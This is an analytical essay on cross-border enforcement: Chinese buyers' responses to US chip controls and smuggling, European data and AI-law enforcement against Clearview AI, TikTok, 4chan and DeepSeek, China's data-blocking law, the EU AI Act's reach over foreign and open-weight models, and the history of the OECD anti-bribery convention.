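China has also restricted imports of Nvidia chips, so observers can see whether the same buyers behave differently when their own government objects.

Chinese buyers quickly found ways round an American chip ban, but they mostly stopped buying a chip the United States allowed when their own government objected to it. The American restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip lasted from April to July 2025. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in roughly that period, many of them Blackwells. After the United States lifted the restriction, Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

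Beijing's power over the companies could explain this even if they did not consider its request more rightful than Washington's. In the model, a home government can raise almost every term on the right-hand side. It can stop chips at the port, which makes detection very likely. The reachable penalty is also huge, because a company like Alibaba depends on the government for permits and contracts. The H20 was also easier to give up than a Blackwell chip, because it was weak enough that Chinese chips could compete with it.

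Secret purchases would be more revealing, because a company that stops importing H20s through customs but buys them from a dealer is evading its own government much as it evades the American one. Epoch AI notes that black-market demand seemed to fall when the United States lifted its restriction, and that it is unclear whether demand recovered after China's limits kept legal sales from resuming.

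The evidence on better chips is less consistent. In late 2025 Beijing told data centres that receive state money to use Chinese chips. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is much stronger than the H20. In January Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the H200 could not enter the country. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports in a photo caption that by March 2026 Huang was announcing that Nvidia would make H200s for Chinese customers again.

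Parts of the Chinese state meanwhile kept buying or financing chips from abroad. The university purchases that C4ADS found were made between July 2025 and January 2026, and the state-owned leasing firm made its loan to Kezhan in late 2025. University officials may have thought that Beijing's preference for Chinese chips did not apply to them. The price of a B300 in Shenzhen more than doubled between April and October 2026, so any official disapproval did not noticeably reduce demand for the best hardware.

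The largest companies may be responding more to pressure from Beijing. 方, citing Reuters, reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. Beijing wants this shift, but companies would also make it if they could no longer get American chips, and the report links it to the shortage. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing state-owned companies with private ones of similar size in the second half of 2025, when the US allowed H20 sales to China. If the state-owned companies cut their orders much more than the private ones did, pressure from Beijing is the more likely cause.

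### Do the controls work despite the leakage?

Defenders of the controls can accept Epoch AI's estimate that smuggling supplies a third of China's AI computing power and still call the controls a success, because China's total is small. According to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 percent in the United States. Epoch also expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

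China's share is weak evidence by itself, because American companies might have bought most of the world's chips anyway. Prices are better evidence, because a B300 server would cost about the same in Shenzhen as in California if Chinese buyers could get as many chips as they wanted. But a company with $100 million could buy about 180 servers at the factory price and only 40 at the October 2026 Shenzhen price. Rental prices have also diverged since the rule on remote access. 方 reports that the price of renting B300s in China rose nearly 10 percent between mid-November and early December, while the American price fell about 7 percent from its October level.

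Whether that counts as success depends on the purpose of the controls. Making computing power several times more expensive probably helps to slow China's AI industry as a whole, even if hundreds of thousands of chips get through. The average price matters much less if the aim is to keep chips out of military laboratories, because an institute with a defence budget can pay $2.5 million for a server and may need only a few dozen chips for a project.

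Scarcity also raises the profit from breaking the rule. The difference between the factory price and the October price in Shenzhen was nearly $2 million a server, about ten times what the dealer in the earlier example stood to make. At a 4 percent chance of detection, it would take an enforceable penalty of about $50 million to deter someone who kept all of it. In practice, several middlemen share the money. If five of them took $400,000 each, the penalty would have to be about $10 million each, which is more than a small trading company is likely to own. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that the company GPU Mart attributed a surge in B300 sales to the American rule of November 2026, and that one vendor in Shenzhen also sells to Russians and Iranians.

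## Data, online-safety and AI laws applied to companies abroad

The United States can make AI chips scarce in China because American companies design most of them. European regulators often have nothing similar to withhold. A company in New York can copy millions of Europeans' photographs from public websites without an office, employee or customer in Europe. A regulator can fine the company and order it to stop, but then needs a way to make it obey.

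### When European data law applies abroad

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 3(2) extends it to companies with no establishment in the EU if they handle personal data to offer goods or services to people there, or to monitor those people's behaviour. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2019), which brings together the national regulators, give the example of a Turkish website that sells photo albums, takes euros and delivers to Germany. The law protects people according to where they are, not their nationality, so a Brazilian tourist in Rome can have rights against the Turkish website.

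Article 3(2) of the GDPR claims broad jurisdiction, even by the standards of the effects ground. Kastlová (2024), in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, written for the EDPB, points out that it requires no substantial effect inside the territory, only that the company target or monitor people there. An app that offers its service to a few dozen people in Portugal could fall under the regulation. Kastlová thinks the policy is reasonable, because a company can now cause harm remotely that once required a local presence, but expects foreign courts to be more willing to reject the claim as excessive.

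Article 27 requires most of these companies to appoint a representative in the EU, often a law firm, that regulators and the public can write to. Draft guidelines in 2018 suggested that regulators could fine the representative for the company's violations, but the final version dropped this. According to A&L Goodbody's *EDPB publishes finalised Guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR*, representatives are directly liable only for their own duties to keep records and answer regulators' questions. Few law firms would take the job for a small annual fee if it exposed them to a client's €20 million fine. But regulators therefore can't collect a company's fines from its representative, which provides only a contact address and some records.

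Companies can also choose not to appoint a representative. The Dutch regulator fined Locatefamily.com, a website that publishes people's addresses and phone numbers, €525,000 for not having one. The fine is difficult to collect because the company has nobody in Europe.

GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since courts do not collect foreign penalties, Kastlová concludes that a European regulator would almost certainly fail to collect one in the United States. American courts identify a penalty by whether the payment is meant to punish or to compensate, so a GDPR fine can count as one even though the GDPR is not criminal law.

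Compensation may therefore be easier to collect abroad than fines. If a European court awarded 10,000 people €500 each, they might be able to collect the €5 million in the United States, as the law firm Wyrick Robbins also suggests. An Arizona court once recognised a Canadian securities regulator's order for the costs of an investigation. But the company could still argue that the European court had no jurisdiction over it, and someone would have to pay for lawsuits in both Europe and the United States.

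The regulator can also ask the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for help. The FTC has agreements with the Dutch and Irish data regulators, but they are voluntary and cover only conduct that both countries prohibit, a condition similar to dual criminality in extradition. According to the compliance firm Captain Compliance, a February 2026 report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), based on answers from 18 regulators, found few binding tools for enforcement outside Europe.

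### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, runs software that searches the public internet for faces, turns each face into a set of numbers, and stores the numbers with the image and its source. When a police officer uploads a photograph of an unknown person, the system returns similar faces with links to where they appeared. The privacy group noyb reports that Clearview claims to have more than 60 billion photos.

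In May 2021 privacy groups complained about Clearview AI to regulators in Britain, France, Italy, Greece and Austria. All five found its practices unlawful, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France also gave it two months to delete the data of people in France, and fined it another €5.2 million when it sent no proof of compliance (EDPB's *Facial recognition*). Austria imposed no fine. The Netherlands opened its own investigation and fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch regulator found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing biometric data, had not properly informed people, had ignored two people's requests to see their data, and had no EU representative (EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*). The EU fines total €95.7 million.

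Clearview denied that Europe had authority over it. After the French fine, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that EU privacy law did not cover a company without customers or offices in France, according to Fortune (2024). The company called the Dutch decision unlawful and "unenforceable", according to Tech Monitor. Ton-That's argument is a weak reading of Article 3(2), because a company can monitor people without having an office or a customer in their country. He also argued that Clearview could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not show citizenship. But the company told Hamburg's regulator that it had deleted certain data, which suggests that it can act on individual requests.

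A better version of the argument is that foreign police do the monitoring, and European regulators should not interfere with how other countries investigate crime. Clearview argued this in Britain, where the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled for Clearview, holding that its activities fell within the law's territorial scope but outside the subject matter the law covers, so the ICO had no jurisdiction (11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*).

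The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025. Clearview had relied on comity, the respect states owe to each other's official acts. But the exclusion it invoked covers only activities that EU member states reserved for themselves, and the tribunal refused to extend it to a private company on the ground that foreign governments buy its services. According to the summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later profiling can count as monitoring, even if no human watches anyone. The law also covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by someone else, such as a police force.

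The ruling left open whether Clearview must pay the fine. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which has yet to decide whether Clearview broke the law, and Clearview then obtained permission to appeal (ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025)). The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), the judges have to decide whether Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, whether its work relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states puts that work outside the law's scope. No judgment seems to have followed by early December.

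Clearview told the court that deleting the data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If so, the gain from disobeying, G, is the value of the whole company, and even a £7.5 million fine that Britain could collect might not have changed its decision. Clearview's reason for fighting only in Britain is less clear. It never formally objected to the Dutch fine and can no longer appeal it (Privacy Laws & Business, *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*), although a British fine is probably no easier to collect in New York than a Dutch one.

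Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines* (2025), a joint investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had paid none of the EU fines by April 2025. Greece tried to deliver its decision through its consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview came to collect the document. A Greek official told Solomon "We don't expect to get the payment" and described the fine as a way to name and shame the company. Italy's regulator was more hopeful. It was trying to notify Clearview through the FTC and thought an American judge might then order the company to cooperate (Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*). Kastlová's analysis suggests that this will not work for collecting the fine itself.

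Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using the service unlawfully, and the Dutch regulator has warned that Dutch organisations that use it would face penalties too. Clearview now appears to be accessible from the EU only through software that hides a user's location. But the regulators also wanted Clearview to stop collecting images of Europeans' faces, and it has less reason to cooperate now that it has lost its European customers.

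The Dutch regulator also said it would investigate whether Clearview's directors were personally liable for knowingly allowing the violations. On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, under a provision of Austrian data law that carries up to a year in prison. Even if a company leaves a market, its managers can still face criminal charges, and they might be arrested if they travel to Europe. However, the complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate. They would have to prove an intention to profit unlawfully or to cause harm, and extradition seems unlikely because copying public photographs is not generally a crime in the United States.

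American law has changed Clearview's behaviour more than European law has. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect biometric data, and in 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit there by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide. Getting money from Clearview has been harder. In another American case, the company could not afford a large cash payment, so the settlement gave the people whose faces it had collected a stake in the company. An appeals court rejected that settlement in July 2026 (Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*).

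### TikTok's Irish company

TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is Chinese, but TikTok has a large subsidiary in Dublin, data centres in Europe, and well over 100 million European users to whom it shows paid advertising. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million. Staff in China had had remote access to European users' data, and TikTok had not shown that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's. The commission gave TikTok six months to comply or stop transferring the data to China.

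TikTok appealed, and an Irish court let the transfers continue in the meantime. The company has committed €12 billion over ten years to storing European data in Europe under outside supervision, a programme it began before the fine. Some of that spending was probably meant to prevent a ban on the app, so it cannot all be attributed to the fine.

Even when a company has assets within reach, Irish fines usually stay unpaid while it appeals, which can take years. In September 2026 the same commission fined Google €403 million over location data and gave it six months to change its practices, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ireland's data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*. Google could delay payment by appealing. But unlike Clearview, which did not even collect its post, Google and TikTok answer the regulator's questions and argue in the Irish courts, because a final judgment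 could be enforced against their Irish bank accounts.

### 4chan and the British speech rules

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires websites to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to keep children away from pornography. It applies to foreign services that have many British users or target the British market, and to some that pose a serious risk to people in Britain. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a service up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

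4chan is an American message board whose users post anonymously. In 2025 Ofcom asked it for its risk assessment and revenue figures. 4chan did not provide them, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 Ofcom added fines totalling £520,000, mostly for not checking users' ages. 4chan's lawyers say it will pay nothing, because its conduct is lawful in the United States, the only country where it operates.

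4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025. They asked the court to declare that Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and have no force in the United States. Ofcom replied that it was immune from the lawsuit as a public authority of a foreign state.

An older case shows that such a lawsuit can fail without helping the foreign regulator. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo sued in California, where a judge held that American courts could not enforce the order. In 2006 an appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case, partly because nobody had yet tried to enforce the order in the United States. By then Yahoo had largely stopped allowing the auctions. Ofcom similarly has little reason to ask an American court to collect its fines.

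Ofcom can instead ask a British court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a website, or internet providers to block it. These orders bind companies in Britain, so Ofcom would not need 4chan's cooperation. Blocking is easy to get round, but it would still reduce 4chan's casual British audience. Several file-sharing services that Ofcom was investigating chose to block British visitors themselves, which satisfied Ofcom. 4chan could easily do the same, so its refusal seems at least partly a matter of principle.

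The US government has taken the side of companies like 4chan. In February 2025, a presidential order against "overseas extortion and unfair fines" threatened tariffs and other responses. Castro (2025), in *Europe's GDPR Fines Against US Firms Are Unfair and Disproportionate*, welcomed the order and urged the government to treat such fines as a trade barrier. That description fits poorly with the fine on TikTok, then Chinese-owned, which was one of the largest under the GDPR. In August 2025, the FTC's chairman warned American technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy a foreign government. The warning works somewhat like a blocking statute, although it protects American users rather than American trade.

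In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions for foreigners who take part in censoring Americans. That December, weeks after the EU fined the social network X €120 million under the EU's online-platform law, the department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from the United States. One of the campaigners lived there, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

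These measures leave European rules in force but change the consequences of enforcing or defying them. An Ofcom official may now have to consider whether enforcement could affect a future US visa, much as a Clearview manager has to consider the risk of travelling to Austria. American support also makes defiance more respectable. 4chan may even gain local standing by defying the rules, which would make S, the loss of local standing in the earlier model, negative.

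### Data that China forbids companies to hand over

Regulators often need a company's records to decide whether it broke the law. China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A similar provision covers personal information. The GDPR has a milder rule that makes a foreign order for personal data enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty.

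The conflict is older than these laws. In 2017 American investigators wanted records from three Chinese banks about a Hong Kong company that had allegedly helped North Korea evade sanctions. Two of the banks had branches in the United States. The third had only correspondent accounts there, which under American law was enough for a subpoena. All three said that Chinese law required the United States to ask the Chinese government for the records. A federal judge found that earlier such requests had produced little and fined each bank $50,000 a day until it complied. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2019.

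Under the 2021 law, a company that hands over data without approval can be fined up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, if the consequences are serious. An American penalty of $50,000 a day reaches that amount in two weeks. But Chinese officials can also suspend the company's business or revoke its licence, and no bank in Shanghai could accept either. The employee who sends the files also faces a personal fine.

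An AI regulator could meet the same obstacle. If a European official asked a developer in Hangzhou for its safety test results and a description of its training data, and the files were on servers in China, the developer might need Beijing's permission to answer. China has already used its newer blocking law against European requests for information about Nuctech. If permission never came, the official could treat the failure to answer as a violation and keep the model off the market, but would still not know whether the model was dangerous.

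### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots) on the EU market, wherever they are based. The act also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the EU. If a firm in India uses an AI system to screen job applications for a German employer and sends back a ranking, both the firm and the employer have duties under the act, even if the system runs only in India.

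A foreign developer of a general-purpose model must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts the model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the AI Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The law therefore requires a form of insider reporting, although the representative sees only what the developer sends it. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need no representative unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with the most computing power.

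The maximum fine for a developer of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For practices that the act bans, the maximum is €35 million or 7 percent. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Officials can enforce a restriction without collecting money from the developer, as they must with a fine, because they can direct it at companies in Europe that distribute the model.

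The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments in 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until at least December 2027. No fine against a developer of a general-purpose model seems to have become public by early December 2026. That is little evidence of weak enforcement so far, since Ireland's case against TikTok took more than three and a half years from opening to fine.

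The most visible enforcement concerns apps that use AI to make naked images of people without their consent. An EU ban on these apps took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission had by then asked Google, Apple and Meta to explain how people come across such apps on their services. The maker of such an app may be an anonymous company registered on an island, but Google, Apple and Meta have billions of euros in Europe, so the EU can enforce the ban through them, much as governments enforce sanctions through banks.

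### Refusing the code, and American objections

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers of general-purpose models a recognised way to show they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The large Chinese developers did not sign.

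The code is voluntary, so a company can refuse to sign it without breaking the law. Meta, which refused, has the same legal duties as the signatories and can expect more questions about how it meets them. It has a large Irish subsidiary and earns a substantial part of its revenue in Europe, so it has good reason to refuse only the voluntary part. It is harder to tell why no Chinese developers have signed. A developer may reject the rules, have few European customers, or want to see what happens to the others first.

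In April 2025, before the code was finished, the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing it. In December the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU kept using its digital rules against American ones, and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target. The EU relies on access to its market to make foreign companies follow its rules, and the US is using access to its own market to try to weaken those rules.

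It is hard to tell how much effect the threats had. The EU postponed parts of the AI Act, but many European companies had asked for a delay, and the technical standards that developers needed were late. The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which affect the largest American developers most. If American pressure had been the main cause of the delay, those duties would probably have been among the first postponed.

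### Excluding a model that anyone can copy

A developer excluded from a market loses only what it earns there. If a developer makes €40 million a year in profit from European customers and complying with European rules would cost €10 million a year, it will probably comply. If it makes only €2 million, it will probably leave, and European users will lose the model while the developer carries on unchanged everywhere else.

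A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, may earn nothing from European users. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's help. The Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model and press websites and cloud companies with European assets to remove it. But nobody can recall the copies on private computers or prevent a European from downloading a new copy from a server abroad.

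In January 2025, Italy's data regulator asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. The model's weights remained available for download. This hardly mattered for privacy, because an Italian company that runs the model on its own servers sends no data to China. It would have mattered a great deal if the regulator had been worried that the model could help people make weapons.

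DeepSeek dropped its refusal to deal with Italy. In January 2026 Italy's consumer authority closed a separate case after the company made binding commitments to warn users more clearly that the chatbot can give false answers. Clearer warnings require little of the company, so this is weak evidence that DeepSeek would accept a more demanding rule to reach Italian users.

Some developers choose to exclude the EU. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, published in 2025, does not allow people or companies based in the EU to use them directly, though Europeans may use products that others build with them. Under Commission guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway takes on the developer's duties. The Commission can then enforce those duties against that company. But a small European software firm that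 downloaded the weights cannot describe how Meta trained the model, and probably could not retrain it to remove a dangerous ability.

Excluding a model from the EU market gives reasonable protection against faults in ordinary use, such as misreading medical records. A hospital or bank is unlikely to build its systems on a model that the Commission has banned, and its insurers and auditors would object if it tried. Exclusion gives much less protection against deliberate misuse, because someone in another country can still use the model to attack a European hospital's computers, even if the hospital itself is barred from using it.

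### Assets within reach and dependence on the market

These cases differ mainly in what the regulator could seize and how much the company wanted to keep its users or customers in the regulator's territory.

| Company and regulator | Assets within reach | Dependence on the market | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, Ireland | Large | High | Appealed the fine, stores more data in Europe |
| Meta, European Commission | Large | High | Refused the voluntary code, still bound by the AI Act |
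| DeepSeek, Italy | Apparently none | Low to moderate | Denied that EU law applied, later made commitments in another case |
| 4chan, Britain | None known | Low | Refused to pay, sued the regulator |
| Clearview AI, EU regulators | None known | Very low | Ignored orders and fines |

Companies with large assets and many customers take part in the process even when they contest the result, while companies with neither can ignore it. The table cannot show whether assets or customers matter more, because the two usually go together: a company with many European customers tends to open European offices.

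A company's dependence on a market may give regulators more leverage than the assets it holds there. Suppose a company has €5 million in a Dublin bank account, makes €20 million a year in profit from Europe and is fined €50 million. If Ireland can only seize the account, the company loses €5 million. But if the company must pay the fine to stay in the European market, paying is worthwhile if it expects to stay for more than two and a half years. The company can also move its money out of Dublin in an afternoon, but it may need years to replace its European customers.

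Threatening to exclude a foreign company from the market works only if the regulator can enforce the exclusion. An app that sells subscriptions through Apple and Google depends on two companies that a European regulator can reach, but a website that takes cryptocurrency and has users willing to hide their location doesn't depend on either. The regulator must also be willing to carry out the threat. Excluding a popular service annoys far more voters than blocking an obscure one, so the companies most dependent on the market may also be the hardest to exclude.

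The home government matters too. Clearview changed its business when a US state's law required it to, although its European assets and customers had not changed. 4chan's own government sympathizes with it, which makes it less likely to give in. A better test of whether assets matter separately from the market would follow companies that open or close a European office while their sales there stay about the same. If they answer regulators' letters only while they have the office, assets have a separate effect.

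## How a foreign rule becomes a local offence

States often try to get other countries to adopt their rules into law, so that those countries' authorities can enforce them. If American law made it a crime to build a face database without people's consent, American prosecutors could bring the case against Clearview, and Europe would have little need to collect its fines from the company.

A state can use threats to press another government to adopt its rule, as the United States did when it wanted Malaysia to control AI chips. It can also offer access to something valuable, as when China rewrote much of its patent and copyright law to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. A government may copy a foreign law without any demand from abroad, as Brazil largely did when it modelled its 2018 data law on the GDPR. Governments can also sign a treaty promising to ban the same act. These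 routes overlap. Brazil's companies, for example, had a commercial interest in making it easy for Europeans to send them data.

One strong reason to reject a foreign rule is that companies that obey it lose business to those that don't. A treaty can remove that reason. Suppose two companies from different countries compete for a contract worth $10 million in profit, and an official will award it to whoever pays a $2 million bribe. If only one company pays, it earns $8 million and the other earns nothing. If both are willing to pay, each has an even chance of winning and expects $4 million. If neither pays, each expects $5 million. Both companies are better off under a ban that binds them both, but each does better still if its own government signs the ban and doesn't enforce it while the other government does.

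A new statute is therefore weak evidence that anyone enforces it, and even weaker evidence that people now think the conduct is wrong. In the model used earlier, a statute can raise the reachable penalty, F, as soon as it satisfies dual criminality and makes extradition possible. The chance of detection, p, rises only if officials or insiders act on the law, and the moral burden, M, may not change.

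### Foreign bribery, from one country's ban to a treaty

In the 1970s, investigations that followed Watergate led more than 400 American companies to admit questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA). Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* explains that the Act forbids corruptly giving foreign officials anything of value to win or keep business. It covers American companies and citizens, foreign companies with securities registered in the United States, and anyone who acts on American territory.

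Nearly every country already punished its own officials for taking bribes, so bribing a foreign official was usually illegal where the official lived. But the payer's home country almost never treated it as an offence. When other countries agreed in 1997 to criminalise foreign bribery, the United States was still the only one that had done so, according to Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. Some states even subsidised the bribes. German companies could deduct many of them from taxable income until 1999, and French companies had similar relief. At a 40 percent tax rate, deducting a $2 million bribe saved a company $800,000.

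American companies complained that they were losing contracts to European and Japanese rivals. Congress kept the FCPA and in 1988 asked the president to seek an agreement with other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Those governments resisted for years. Corruption scandals in Europe and campaigning by Transparency International helped change their position, and in December 1997 they signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which took effect in February 1999.

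Each country that joins the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention must make it a crime to bribe a foreign official in international business. Under Article 5, prosecutors may not consider national economic interest or relations with another state. The convention also makes foreign bribery an extraditable offence between members, which removes much of the dual criminality problem. Members review each other's laws and enforcement. A country cannot veto the findings about itself, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026).

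### Who enforces the bribery ban

By the end of 2021, the convention's members had criminally sanctioned 687 people and 264 companies, but only 25 of the 44 had done so. The table gives OECD figures for some of the larger exporters.

| Country | Share of world exports (%) | People sanctioned | Companies sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0 | 122 | 155 |
| Germany | 7.3 | 354 | 12 |
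| Japan | 3.3 | 13 | 2 |
| France | 3.2 | 23 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 3.1 | 25 | 16 |
| Netherlands | 3.1 | 2 | 9 |
| South Korea | 2.7 | 25 | 9 |
| Italy | 2.5 | 19 | 9 |
| Ireland | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Switzerland | 2.1 | 14 | 12 |
| Russia | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mexico | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 1.8 | 2 | 0 |

The United States accounted for 59 percent of the companies. Germany's figure for people is not comparable with the others, because it includes some related offences and cases that prosecutors closed in return for a payment. A country that has sanctioned nobody may still have brought prosecutions. Finland had no sanctions, but its courts had acquitted 18 people and four companies. Ireland had neither convictions nor acquittals.

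By the end of 2024 the totals had risen to 752 people and 315 companies, but 16 of the now 46 members had still not reported a single sanction. The OECD calculates that new criminal sanctions on people fell from about 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year afterwards, while sanctions on companies rose from about 12 a year to 17.

Outside pressure on weak enforcers has had mixed results. Spain had fully carried out only 15 of the 70 recommendations from its 2022 review and had done nothing about 34, according to The National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025). Britain changed more. In December 2006 its Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia after Saudi officials threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The other members criticised Britain, American prosecutors obtained $400 million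 from BAE in 2010, and Parliament passed a much stricter bribery law the same year.

France strengthened its enforcement after American prosecutors had punished French companies. In 2014 the engineering company Alstom agreed to pay the United States $772 million over bribes in several countries. Two years later France created an anti-corruption agency and let prosecutors settle cases with companies. When Airbus agreed in 2020 to pay about €3.6 billion to France, Britain and the United States, more than half went to France. A 2019 report to the French prime minister described American laws of this kind as weapons of economic warfare, and one of its aims was to keep such cases in French hands, so French politicians had not necessarily come to think better of American enforcement.

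Cooperation has nevertheless become more common. An OECD study found 31 cases between December 2008 and March 2026 in which several countries coordinated their action against a company, according to anticor.world (2026). In the first, the German engineering company Siemens agreed to pay American and German authorities about $1.6 billion over bribery, much of which took place after Germany had made it a crime.

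Conviction counts cannot show whether companies pay fewer bribes. The political scientists Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky studied bribery by surveying foreign investors in Vietnam. Some managers saw a list of harmless business practices, others saw the same list with bribery added, and all reported only how many items applied to their company. If the average was 1.5 on the short list and 1.8 on the long one, about 30 percent of companies had paid bribes, though nobody could tell which ones. Jensen and Malesky found that bribery by companies from the convention's member countries fell relative to bribery by other companies after monitoring became tougher around 2010. The managers may have become more afraid of exposure without thinking bribery any worse.

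### The American pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in FCPA enforcement. The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping* quotes him as saying that the law "sounds good on paper but in practicality, it's a disaster". The order cited the competitiveness of American companies, a reason that is hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the convention.

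The pause ended in June, when the Justice Department issued new guidelines. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the department dropped about half of its open FCPA investigations and that its specialist unit shrank from 32 prosecutors to 22. The department resolved only two corporate cases in 2025, although three individual defendants were convicted at trial. The guidelines direct prosecutors to consider whether the bribery harmed identifiable American companies, and not to single out defendants by nationality. But a test based on harm to American companies will tend to favour cases against their foreign rivals, which could strengthen the French suspicion that the rule serves American business.

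If other countries had enforced the convention only under American pressure, their enforcement should now decline. So far it does not appear to have collapsed. Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint taskforce of prosecutors in 2025. In March 2026 France and the United States jointly resolved a case against the medical device company Balt, and the Dutch authorities acted against other companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for March 2026* (2026). But bribery investigations usually take years, so some of this work began before the pause. The number of new investigations that other members open from 2025 onwards would be better evidence.

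Indonesia, Thailand and Mauritius asked to join the convention in 2025, so some countries outside it still saw value in joining despite the pause. But Indonesia and Thailand also want to join the OECD, which expects its members to adopt the convention, so they may have asked mainly to get into the OECD.

### Malaysia's permit for American chips

Singapore charged people with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia. The Star's *No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case* (2025) reported in March that Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, had found no breach of the country's own export law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, though officials were still checking other laws. On 14 July, the ministry introduced its permit rule for high-performance AI chips of American origin.

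The ministry used the catch-all power in section 12 of the existing act, so it did not need a new act of parliament. The power covers goods that will serve a "restricted activity", meaning work on weapons of mass destruction or dealings with people who do such work. After receiving the trader's 30-day notice, the ministry decides whether to allow the shipment under a permit.

The ministry's announcement covered all exports of these chips, according to The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports*, but Baker McKenzie points out that the ministry's directive applies only if there is a possible link to weapons of mass destruction. A trader who sends chips to a Chinese company for an ordinary chatbot could therefore argue that no permit was necessary. The ministry called the measure a stopgap while it considered adding the chips to the main control list, which would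 end this argument.

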